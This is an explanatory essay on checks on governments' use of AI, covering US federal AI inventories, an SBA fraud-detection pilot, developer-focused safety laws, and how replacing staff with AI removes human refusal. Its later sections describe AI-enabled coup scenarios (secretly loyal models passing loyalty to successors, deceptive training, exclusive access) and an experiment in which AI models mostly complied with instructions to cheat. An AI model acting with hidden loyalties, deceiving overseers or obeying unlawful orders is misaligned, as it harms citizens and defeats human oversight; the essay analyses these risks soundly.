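# Checks and balances on governments' use of AI

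## What governments do with AI and what a check on it is

Checks and balances on governments' use of AI are ways to stop a public body, such as a tax office, police force, army or welfare ministry, from misusing AI, or to expose and undo the misuse. A judge, a parliamentary committee, an auditor, the company that supplied the software, or a clerk who refuses to act on its output can all serve as checks. Most of these checks are far older than AI and developed when governments could act only through people.

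State deployment is the use of an AI system by a public body to carry out its own functions, whoever built the system. Governments also develop AI (a military laboratory trains a model), regulate it (a parliament makes companies test their products) and fund it (a science ministry pays for a university's computers). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for US federal agencies, governs the agencies' own use of AI through its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A footnote in the memorandum distinguishes deployment from regulation. The memorandum does not apply when an agency examines a company's AI tool to find out whether the tool breaks the law, but it does apply when the agency uses the same tool on somebody else.

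The words "whoever built the system" matter because governments buy much of their AI. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed US federal uses whose origin the agencies disclosed. OMB's definition of AI includes even simple machine learning but excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. This distinction is workable for deciding what agencies must report, but it makes little difference to someone who has lost benefits because of an automatic calculation.

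### Five groups of use

Governments use AI in roughly five areas: benefits and tax, policing and immigration, intelligence, the military, and general administration. These areas overlap, but it is useful to separate them because the law treats them very differently.

Benefits and tax agencies commonly use AI to choose whom to examine. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, began using AI to classify returns and select issues for examination in 2017, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). An audit takes the taxpayer's time and money even when the return is sound. According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, the Treasury's inspector general for tax, who audits the IRS from inside the executive branch, found that a high percentage of the examinations that came from the agency's selection models ended with no change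 in the tax owed.

One use of AI in policing and immigration is machine translation, which US border officers use when no interpreter is available. Sanders and Schneier (2026) defend it in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, arguing that an officer with a competent translation tool is better than one who cannot communicate with the person in front of him. They are more worried by a system under development at the Federal Bureau of Prisons that would score new inmates for their potential for misconduct before they have done anything wrong in custody, but they concede that prisons have used statistics to classify inmates for decades.

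The military example rests on press reports. Brookings cites the Wall Street Journal for the claim that the US Department of Defense used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, in the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The department reportedly got access to it through a contract with Palantir, a data-analysis company. Intelligence uses are even harder to illustrate, because US intelligence agencies publish no list of them. Sanders and Schneier mention that Palantir also works for the CIA, but outsiders can say little about what its software does there.

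General administration is the work an office does to keep itself running. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Look Beyond AI Pilots to Build Mission-Ready Capabilities* (2026), the State Department has an in-house assistant, State Chat, which one of its officials estimates saves users about two hours a week, and a media-monitoring tool, Northstar, which helps staff brief senior officials. Not all uses in this group are harmless. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* describes two tools at a federal agency for children and families that search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with the president's orders against diversity programmes. These tools review documents, much as State Chat does, but they also let political leaders check every grant file for compliance, which they could hardly have done by hand.

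### How much of it there is

The best American figure comes from the inventory of AI uses that federal agencies must compile each year. It had 3,611 entries as of 13 April 2026, of which 1,818 were deployed or in pilot, according to a Washington Examiner commentary, *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Both numbers match OMB's release of 14 April, as reported in Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the same total, from 56 agencies.

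Only about half of the entries are systems in use. Most of the rest are still in development or acquisition, and roughly 9% of all entries are uses that agencies have retired, according to FedScoop. Growth is also hard to interpret. Government Executive reports a rise of 105% from a 2024 count of 1,757, while Brookings reports 69%, and its percentages imply a 2024 total of about 2,130. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to a change in reporting rather than in use, according to FedScoop. Without NASA, the government would still have added about 1,000 entries.

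The number of entries is also a poor measure of how widely AI is available in government, because one entry may cover a tool that thousands of employees can use. An OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The 445 entries that agencies class as "high-impact" are a better guide to what is at stake. OMB defines these as uses where the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. By the Washington Examiner's count, the Department of Veterans Affairs reports 215 of them, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55.

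The inventory has large gaps, some of them deliberate. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and lets every other agency leave out AI used in national security systems. Two of the five groups are therefore almost entirely missing. The guidance also exempts most basic and applied research. Agencies list twenty routine uses of commercial products, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code, on a separate checklist unless they are high-impact. Agencies may also withhold entries from the public version where disclosure law allows it, but not merely to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment.

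That last allowance may explain many of the omissions. The IRS had 225 AI uses in its own inventory in December 2025, ExecutiveGov reports, while the Treasury's public list showed 61 for the IRS, according to FedScoop. The federal count also excludes state and city governments, which run most American police forces. Brookings notes that it omits any AI brought into agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Some agencies also fail to report what they have. The figure of 3,611 is best read as a count of the uses that civilian federal agencies were willing and able to list.

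### What counts as a check

A check is the power of one person or body to block, delay, expose or reverse what another does. Exposure counts as a check, even though it stops nothing by itself, because courts, legislatures and voters can act only on what they know about.

An internal check sits inside the executive, the branch of government that carries out the law and includes the head of government, ministries, agencies, police and armed forces. External checks sit outside the executive. The location matters because an executive can remove its own auditors. American presidents have dismissed inspectors general, who examine agencies from within the executive, and Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* lists mass firings of them among the recent strains on the American system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does similar work for Congress. Just Security's *Government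 Use of AI is Expanding* treats that position as an advantage in holding agencies to account, but doubts that GAO has the authority to make them change.

Checks also differ in timing. A prior check operates before an AI system is used, as when a reviewer refuses to approve it, while a later check operates after the system has acted, as when a court awards compensation. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare argue that AI systems may act too quickly for a judge to intervene, leaving injured people to seek remedies afterwards, which are harder to win against the federal government.

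Finally, checks differ in who can abolish them. OMB's memorandum is a rule the executive made for itself. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum in April 2025, and the next administration can replace it without anyone else's approval. A statute requires OMB to issue such guidance but leaves it wide latitude over the content. OMB also states that the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a citizen cannot claim rights under it in court. The inventory also began within the executive, as an order in the last days of the first Trump administration, but Congress later wrote it into law, as FedScoop recounts. A president who wanted to end it would now need Congress to repeal the statute. France went further in 2016 with its Digital Republic Act, which, according to Sanders and Schneier, entitles people to be told when an algorithm has automated an administrative decision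 about them and to appeal to a human reviewer.

The executive cannot repeal a check that is set in statute, but agencies may still fail to comply with it. For example, the Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans, published its first AI inventory only in March 2026, two months after that year's deadline, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

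### One system, from developer to borrower

The SBA also offers a good example of a single system to follow through the whole chain. It ran large relief programmes for small businesses during the pandemic and is now using Palantir software to look for fraud in them. ExecutiveGov reports that the tools are meant to flag anomalies and signs of coordinated schemes, and SBA (2026) says they are meant to "surface data and leads". Investigators cannot open every file and will start with the ones the software picks out, so the effect is close to a ranking, although the agency has not described a ranked list.

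The developer is the first possible check. Palantir could have declined to sell its product, or sold it under a use policy, which sets out what a customer may and may not do with it. Either would have been a prior, external check. Where a contractor's product runs on another company's model, as in the reported Venezuela case, both companies can refuse. A company that refuses can lose government business. The Trump administration ordered agencies to drop Anthropic after the company would not allow its AI to be used for surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Government Executive.

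The SBA then signed a $300,000 contract in January 2026 for what contracting documents called a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", according to FedScoop. Officials could have refused to sign, or insisted on terms about testing and data. Congress could have withheld the money or required its own approval for systems of this type, but a legislature is unlikely to notice a purchase that small unless a rule requires someone to report it.

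Most of the formal stopping points come next, inside the agency and before the software goes into use. OMB presumes that AI for detecting fraud against government services is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for an agency's action. That label brings a series of duties:

- The agency must test the system and write an impact assessment.
- A reviewer who had no part in the development must examine the assessment.
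- A named official must sign to accept the risk.
- If the system does not comply, the agency must stop using it.

The agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing or certify a small, short pilot as exempt. Any of these people could halt the project, but they all work for the agency that wants it.

At the SBA, the process seems to have stalled at the decision whether to label a fraud pilot high-impact. Managers told the inspector general that it was not, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent", in the words of the inspector general's advisory. The inspector general disagreed, FedScoop reports, and also found that the pilot was missing from the inventory and that the agency had not convened its AI governance board. Across the government, more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lack some of the required risk information, Brookings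 calculates. ExecutiveGov reports that two of five high-impact IRS models that help select cases had no documented impact assessment, and that the agency has promised to finish the assessments by November 2026. By then they cannot serve as a prior check, because the models are already running.

People have to pursue the leads that the software produces. An investigator can look at a flagged loan and close the file, and a prosecutor can decline the case. A staff shortage can also stop leads from being pursued, without anyone exercising judgement. According to FedScoop, an IRS official told GAO that the agency might shelve a model for flagging tax returns because there may be nobody left to do the audits.

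The inspector general's advisory on the SBA was a later, internal check. It exposed the problem and made six recommendations, all of which the agency accepted, but it did not switch anything off. The same office is also one of the SBA's partners in the fraud crackdown, according to ExecutiveGov. That is awkward, because the office may want to use leads from a tool it audits. From outside the executive, GAO had already criticised the SBA's reporting in May 2026, and a House committee advanced a bill that month to make the agency report on its AI every year.

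The SBA has announced suspensions of more than 150,000 pandemic borrowers, according to a law firm's briefing, Goodwin's *SBA Analytics Initiative May Accelerate Pandemic-Era Relief Fraud Enforcement* (2026). Nothing published links a given suspension to the Palantir software. Goodwin advises recipients to review their applications, keep their records, weigh their defences and consider voluntary repayment. OMB's memorandum would offer them human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but only if the SBA accepts that the system is high-impact. Otherwise, a borrower can file an administrative appeal or go to court, but may do so without ever learning that software picked out the loan.

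## Why AI safety law is aimed at developers

One of the first public controversies over machine learning was about a government's use of it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica claimed that software American courts used to predict reoffending was biased. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, credits that report with prompting both research and regulation. The early rules dealt with how AI was used. From May 2018 the EU's data protection regulation required organisations to tell people about the logic of automated decisions, including decisions on benefits. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, followed product-safety law and focused on what people would use AI for.

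The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 moved the debate from how AI is used to the models themselves. European legislators added late requirements for generative AI to the AI Act, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to study the technology's risks. Much of the AI safety law since then applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A police force or benefits office that uses one of those models usually has no duties under these laws.

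### The argument for regulating developers

Supporters of regulating developers argue that a model acquires its dangerous abilities during training, before anybody has decided what to use it for. Only a few companies can afford this training, and they need so many chips and such large data centres that a government can find them. The harms people fear most are accidents, models that escape their makers' control, and private misuse, such as a terrorist getting help with a biological weapon. Governments have the courts, inspectors and penalties to make companies take precautions. They conclude that the law should act on a few developers before release instead of pursuing millions of users afterwards.

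Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, defends the point about training well. Engineers can trace a fault in an aircraft's autopilot to code that a person wrote, but nobody can yet do the same with a trained model or predict what a larger one will be able to do. She compares these models to electricity, which governments regulate both directly and through the appliances that use it.

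Her most striking example partly supports a different conclusion, though. When someone trains a publicly available model further on insecure computer code, it may also start advising people to deal with an unsatisfactory spouse by hiring a hitman. That shows how little anyone understands these models. But the change comes from further training, which a customer could do after the developer had finished. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, allows for some of this. The computing power that a developer spends on later fine-tuning counts towards the bill's threshold, and a significant new feature can require a new risk assessment.

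The point about training also fits government use badly. The IRS began using AI to select tax returns in 2017, when no model was close to the scale these laws address, and even a small statistical model can lead to an audit of the wrong taxpayer. Much of the danger of a public body's AI comes from the records the body holds and its legal power to act on the output. An agency can turn a model that summarises documents into a surveillance tool, without further training, by connecting it to people's private messages.

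The claim that few companies can train such models is stronger. The FRONTIER Act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips running at full speed would need nearly four months. The bill has a separate tier for "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Only these companies need an assessment from a government-licensed outside verifier.

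But the few companies are not all in one country, and some give their models away. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists examples of frontier models from eight companies, three of them Chinese. Several of these models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model and run it. The developer cannot cut off an agency that runs its own copy.

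Chips are fairly easy to count when sellers need permission to export them. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), licensing records show that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. Yet in November the department had to issue a rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Governments can also learn from a data centre only that somebody may be training a model, not what the model can do. Hadfield's main complaint is that trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements keep governments from finding that out.

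A government's own use of AI is even harder to detect. An agency can run a model on a few rented servers, and the US inventory of government AI use omits the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. This is a practical reason to regulate training first, although a legislature could remove much of the difficulty by ordering agencies to report what AI they use.

### Whom the laws bind

California's SB 53, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025, was the first American state law specifically on frontier AI safety. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law also sets up reporting of critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. It binds the companies that train frontier models but places no duties on state or federal agencies that merely use them.

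The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" also excludes "lawful federal government activity", as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains. The reason may be that an American state generally cannot regulate federal agencies. That would not explain why the FRONTIER Act contains almost the same exclusion, since Congress can regulate them. The two definitions are so similar that the federal drafters probably took the phrase from California.

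The rest of the definition matters more than the exclusion. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion. The model must also have helped with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

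Most misuse of AI by a state would fall outside the bill's definition. A welfare ministry that wrongly cuts off thousands of families does so over months, in many separate decisions. An unlawful surveillance programme run by officials has human oversight. If the SBA's suspensions of pandemic borrowers turned out to rest on bad leads from software, the losses could be large but would not fall into any of the bill's categories. The definition therefore presupposes a judgement about which harms matter most.

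New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. In June 2025, when Bommasani and colleagues published their report, legislators in both states were considering bills that would require frontier companies to publish safety protocols for the most severe risks and undergo annual third-party audits. These duties apply to companies that build models, so a state agency that buys a model does not take them on.

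The EU's AI Act is broader. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", which is whoever develops the model and puts it on the European market. These duties include documentation and, for the most capable models, risk evaluation. A public authority can be a provider, so a ministry that marketed its own model would have to comply, but a ministry that used someone else's would not. Other parts of the Act do regulate public bodies that use high-risk systems, with an exemption for military and national security purposes.

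In the United States, Congress may draw a sharper line between AI development and use. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a draft from two House members in June 2026 would have stopped states from regulating the development of models but left them free to regulate use. The FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but preserve state rules for deployers, users and state procurement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand as well. Under either version, a state could still decide what AI its own police may buy.

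### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and has four layers:

- Each company monitors what its models can do during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
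- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An external auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
- A committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

All of these duties fall on companies. Trump also signed the accord, but the terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) contain no commitment about how agencies will use the companies' models. An executive order from the same day does apply to agencies, but it concerns terminology. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the order tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows and calls for a federal definition of the new term within 60 days.

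The signatories promise controls to ensure that the technology "behaves as intended". This is a sensible standard for accidents and loss of control, but it does not help against misuse by the customer. A model that an agency uses for unlawful surveillance may behave exactly as the agency intends.

### How regulating developers can strengthen the executive

The last step in the argument, that the state can enforce the rules, assumes that the people running the state are trustworthy. If they are not, their powers over developers may give them more control of AI. In the extreme case, a leader who wanted to use AI to stage a coup would also be in charge of the regulator.

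Hadfield's registration scheme is a mild form of regulation that shows how this could happen. Developers would have to tell a national registry how they trained a model, what tests they ran and what they know about its abilities and risks, but they would not have to meet any safety standard. The registry would keep the disclosures confidential within the government. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, so suspending its registration would work as an "off-switch".

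That would be valuable if a developer discovered a dangerous ability that its competitors had not tested for. But the government would also know more than the public, legislators or courts about what the best models could do, and could quickly stop businesses from using one. Hadfield takes the idea of making things "legible" to the state from James Scott. Her history of registration includes land maps for tax collectors and surnames that colonial powers imposed to make administration easier, which helped those states govern whether or not they governed well.

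According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could also issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

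An administration might benefit from the power to issue such an order without ever using it. When the Trump administration ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, the company could still sell to everyone else. A company that feared a suspension of its main model would have much more reason to give in. A secretary might also restrict a model's release to the public while agencies went on using it, because the U.S. House of Representatives bill excludes lawful federal activity from "catastrophic risk".

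The bill contains some protection against this. The secretary's finding must be in writing, which gives a court something to review, and the GAO would report to Congress every year on the market for outside verifiers. The government would license these verifiers, not the developers, so it would have no routine power to approve each model. But an under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would grant and revoke the licences. The licensing criteria require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry but do not mention independence from the government.

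An executive may also choose not to enforce safety rules, or try to stop others from making them. In 2026, Utah legislators considered a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House wrote to the state senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In August, after officials met the leading AI companies at the White House, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was not publishing its rules for frontier models. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials are applying unpublished rules fairly, or at all.

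This is an argument about who should hold emergency powers and who should review their use, not an argument against regulating developers. A statute could, for example, require a court to confirm a suspension within days or make the secretary report every order to Congress. It could also require agencies to stop using a model that the public is barred from using.

### Two replies

Supporters of developer regulation can reply that it restrains governments indirectly, because governments buy from the same companies as everyone else. When a model undergoes security testing, both the tax offices and the banks that use it benefit. Procurement officials can ask companies about their published safety frameworks, and an incident report may warn an agency about a fault in a product it already uses.

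The case for aiming safety law at developers is good where the danger is a defective model, but much weaker where the danger is a public body misusing a model that works. Better testing and security make a model more reliable, which also makes it more useful to an agency acting unlawfully, unless the developer has trained the model to refuse or written limits into the contract. Frontier safety statutes mainly address catastrophic risk and do not tell developers which government customers to turn away.

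The other reply is that governments already answer to constitutions, courts and voters, while AI companies had few rules written for them. This reply has some merit, because legislators who saw a gap in the law had reason to fill it. Hadfield, for example, finds it striking that the United States has no registration requirement specific to AI, although it registers cars, pesticides and medical devices.

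Legislators decided that frontier AI called for precautions before anything went wrong, even though companies could already be sued or prosecuted. The same reasoning applies to government agencies. A constitution may forbid unreasonable searches and unfair hearings, but it does not usually require an agency to test its software before using it, and people who are harmed cannot sue until they find out about it.

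### Who proposes the rules

The focus on developers may also stem partly from who works on AI safety and who pays them. These explanations are common, but the evidence for them is uneven.

There is decent evidence that knowledge about frontier models is concentrated in the companies that develop them. Hadfield points out that academic researchers cannot reproduce the largest models, and that employers require secrecy from the people who could answer some of the most important questions about them. Researchers who want to study these systems therefore have a strong reason to work at a developer or cooperate with one. They might naturally think first about training and testing, but they would not necessarily neglect governments.

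Three advocacy groups brought SB 53, a bill about AI developers, to the California legislature: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, 2025). The legislature's record of the bill's source does not show what these groups think about limits on government use of AI, or whether they would have succeeded in proposing such limits.

The funding explanation is more speculative. Donors who worry about catastrophes from advanced AI will naturally fund work on advanced AI. To show that these donors steered the field away from governments, one would need to know which proposals they rejected, or how researchers' topics changed once they had grants.

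Another explanation is that a separate group of scholars and campaigners took up public-sector algorithms. Hadfield's history partly supports this, since concern about biased decisions came years before the debate on frontier models and continued alongside it in state legislatures. But these scholars and campaigners often start with companies too. EPIC, an American privacy group, designed its *AI Legislation Scorecard* (2024) mainly for judging laws on commercial AI, adding that government agencies should meet the same standards "where applicable". In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, MacCleery (2026) criticises the White House's legislative framework for having no limits on surveillance and lists the government's use of personal data as a weapon among the risks of AI. She still proposes assigning the risks and costs to industry, which she thinks can most easily deal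 with them.

Governments also influence the agenda by choosing what to ask experts. Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues say they focused on frontier models because they understood his request that way. They do not claim to cover every way people can misuse AI.

### The libertarian alternative

Some libertarians want to regulate the government's use of AI instead of the industry. A Forbes column argued for this in spring 2024, days after the Biden administration issued its rules for federal agencies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, reposted the column's opening as *Model Legislation On Artificial Intelligence To Regulate Government, Not Big Tech* (2024). The columnist summarised the proposal in the institute's *This model AI legislation would regulate government instead of the private sector*.

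The column proposes an "AI Bill of Rights" that would limit federal agencies' use of AI, protect privacy and civil liberties, and prohibit government funding of private AI projects. It argues that government misuse is more urgent than corporate misuse because companies already face liability and lawsuits. It also raises the concern that subsidies and partnerships let officials steer a young industry.

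The point about government use has become stronger since then. The column cited a GAO count of about 1,200 current and planned AI uses at 20 agencies, but only about 200 of those uses had got beyond planning. The 2026 inventory lists 1,818 uses in pilot or deployment. The counts are not strictly comparable, but agencies plainly use AI much more than they did.

The point about liability is less convincing. A lawsuit comes after the harm, which is little help if the harm is a pandemic, and it may be hard to prove which model contributed. Companies may also become less exposed to lawsuits. MacCleery reports that the White House framework of March 2026 urges Congress to shield developers from liability. The ban on funding private projects would not itself limit the state's use of AI, since an agency that stopped subsidising AI companies could still buy their products and use them to watch people.

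Even opponents of AI regulation do not all share this emphasis on government use. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified in March 2024 at a House hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". He mainly argued that the country needed a national policy favourable to innovation and that Biden's executive order was no substitute for one.

A legislature can regulate both AI developers and the government agencies that use AI. It could require developers to test their models and require agencies to get approval before using those models for surveillance. According to Lau and colleagues, after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, they and outside groups signalled that they would examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools.

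## How human staff limit rulers, and what changes when AI replaces them

Constitutions and courts can restrain a government partly because its leaders depend on other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to cut off opponents' benefits, raid a newspaper or stay in office after losing an election needs clerks, police officers and soldiers to do the work, and some of them may not cooperate. If AI systems did the work instead, the president would no longer need those people to cooperate.

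### Why dependence on staff is a check

Even dictators rely on other people to stay in power, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study for Forethought, an AI strategy research institute. Armies need soldiers, ministries need civil servants, and the economy that pays for both needs workers.

Human staff have reasons to refuse an unlawful order. In the United States, as O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter explain in Lawfare, the law protects civil servants from punishment at work if they refuse to break it, and a later president may prosecute those who obeyed. Staff also have their own moral and political commitments. Those who do not dare to refuse openly can work slowly or talk to a journalist. The public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in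 2013 because people inside the government spoke up.

An AI system has none of these motives unless somebody builds in a substitute. It has no career or liberty to lose, and an agency will want it to keep secrets.

No statute requires a president to have thousands of willing helpers, because until now nobody could govern without them. Whistleblower laws protect employees who speak out, but they do not require an agency to have any employees. An agency could therefore lawfully and unintentionally remove this check, and lose potential witnesses, by replacing employees with software to save money. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter add that AI agents can act online without revealing whom they work for. If one hacked a rival politician, investigators might struggle to trace the attack to the government.

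Scholars disagree about how obedient these systems would be. The Lawfare article predicts that, unless the law requires otherwise, government AI will be optimised to obey officials and ultimately the president. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think public scrutiny will push designers to make government systems follow the law as well, but they worry that a determined leader could overcome that pressure, especially in a war or other emergency.

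The best experimental evidence is about cheating for small sums of money. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a game in which players see a die roll in private and earn more for reporting higher numbers. They asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report the rolls, then gave those instructions to 975 other people and to AI models. When told to cheat as much as possible, about half of the human agents refused, even though they earned more by complying, while the models overwhelmingly complied. Adding prohibitions to the models' instructions reduced the cheating but usually did not end it, and the most effective prohibitions were those that named the specific task.

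The stakes were only a few cents, and the models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The experiment is good evidence that the models complied by default, but weaker evidence of what a developer could achieve by training a model to refuse.

Delegating to a machine may also make the people who give the orders less honest. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. About 75% asked for honesty when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, and only about 15% did when they could set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people finding it morally harder to ask for something dishonest in plain words. A minister could likewise tell a fraud-detection system to maximise the money it recovers, without ordering anyone to accuse innocent people. The effect seems to depend on how vague the instruction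 is, though. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply the argument to an extreme case, a coup by a handful of people or even one person. They are writing about AI that is better than top human experts at strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots that could replace soldiers. Such AI was far beyond what existed when they wrote, but they say many researchers consider it plausible within five or ten years.

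Their most direct concern about state deployment is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state might insist that military robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. In one of their scenarios, designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority when the two conflict. The army deploys the robots quickly because a rival is arming, and nobody involved needs to be planning a coup. The omission matters only when the head of state gives an illegal order.

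AI could also have secret loyalties, most likely to an executive at the company that developed it. The executive could replace staff with obedient AI and tell it to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would do the same to its successor, and eventually the armed forces would deploy one of these models. Forethought's researchers acknowledge that this would currently be very hard to do unnoticed. Developers can already train models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception is basic and easy to discover. The danger would grow if AI took over AI research, because fewer people would see how a model was made.

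The third danger is exclusive access. A few officials or executives could keep the most capable models for themselves, perhaps on security grounds, and use them to plan a takeover, find loopholes in the constitution or hack the army's systems. This could happen even if government offices used no AI. Opponents would have to respond with weaker tools.

These scenarios do not show how likely a coup is. The researchers argue convincingly that a coup could succeed before an army replaces all its soldiers, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that 10% of military AI systems could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designing military AI to do nothing when the law is unclear could therefore help a plotter who controls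 the few systems that do act, even though that design seems cautious.

### The president's preferences in every office

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, is concerned with AI that exists now or will within a few years. A law professor and former Justice Department attorney, he describes five mechanisms that could concentrate power in the American presidency:

- AI-driven attacks on infrastructure could keep the country in a state of emergency, when courts and Congress give presidents more latitude.
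- Automated enforcement could catch nearly every violation of the law, so officials would no longer have to choose which cases to pursue.
- A government could flood the public with personalised propaganda.
- National security secrecy could hide AI systems whose decisions are already hard to explain and too fast to review.
- AI could apply the president's preferences to decisions throughout the executive branch.

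The first four mechanisms expand what a president can do, while the last gives him more control over the people who carry out his orders. American lawyers have long debated the "unitary executive", the theory that the president must control all executive power because the constitution gives it to one person. In practice no president could control all of it. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen. One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees, and civil servants may delay an instruction, misread it or never hear of it.

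Rozenshtein imagines "TrumpGPT", a model trained on a president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Agencies would use it to check every memo against the president's priorities. He estimates that even a studious president has time for only 20 or 30 major issues. The model could produce a presidential opinion on all the others, for example by comparing a draft rule on wetlands permits with what the president had said about energy. Aides would occasionally show the president a sample of its decisions and correct the model where he disagreed.

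He says part of this has already happened. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. It later used AI to judge from employees' weekly reports whether their work was essential. A government could use the same technology to search other messages for signs of disloyalty.

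Monitoring of this kind weakens the check without replacing anyone. An official can quietly delay an order only if her superiors do not notice, and she will hesitate to contact a journalist if software reads her messages. The check could therefore weaken long before AI can do her job.

However, the president may not have any preferences to copy. For *The Diffuse Executive* (2023), Bernstein and Rodríguez interviewed 39 current and former administrators from 11 federal agencies. The administrators usually understood a president's broad values but rarely knew what he wanted on a specific question, and they assumed that on many questions he had no view. Political appointees often pursued projects of their own. Even in the main exception, the rules for the Affordable Care Act, the White House mostly managed the schedule and tested whether the agency's choices would survive a lawsuit.

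A model that gave the president's opinion on wetlands permits would therefore often produce one he had never formed. Much of the power would go to whoever chose its training data and decided which answers to show him. Civil servants would still lose their discretion, but the president might gain less of it than the theory predicts.

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, thinks the larger gain in power would come from sending information up to the president. DiNapoli's *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* proposes a single model for the Oval Office that draws on classified and unclassified data through separate AI agents, perhaps one for each department. The president could use it to compare courses of action in a crisis. A president could also find out which orders nobody had carried out, which would help with the part of Truman's complaint that concerns knowledge. DiNapoli acknowledges that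 the model might tell presidents what they want to hear.

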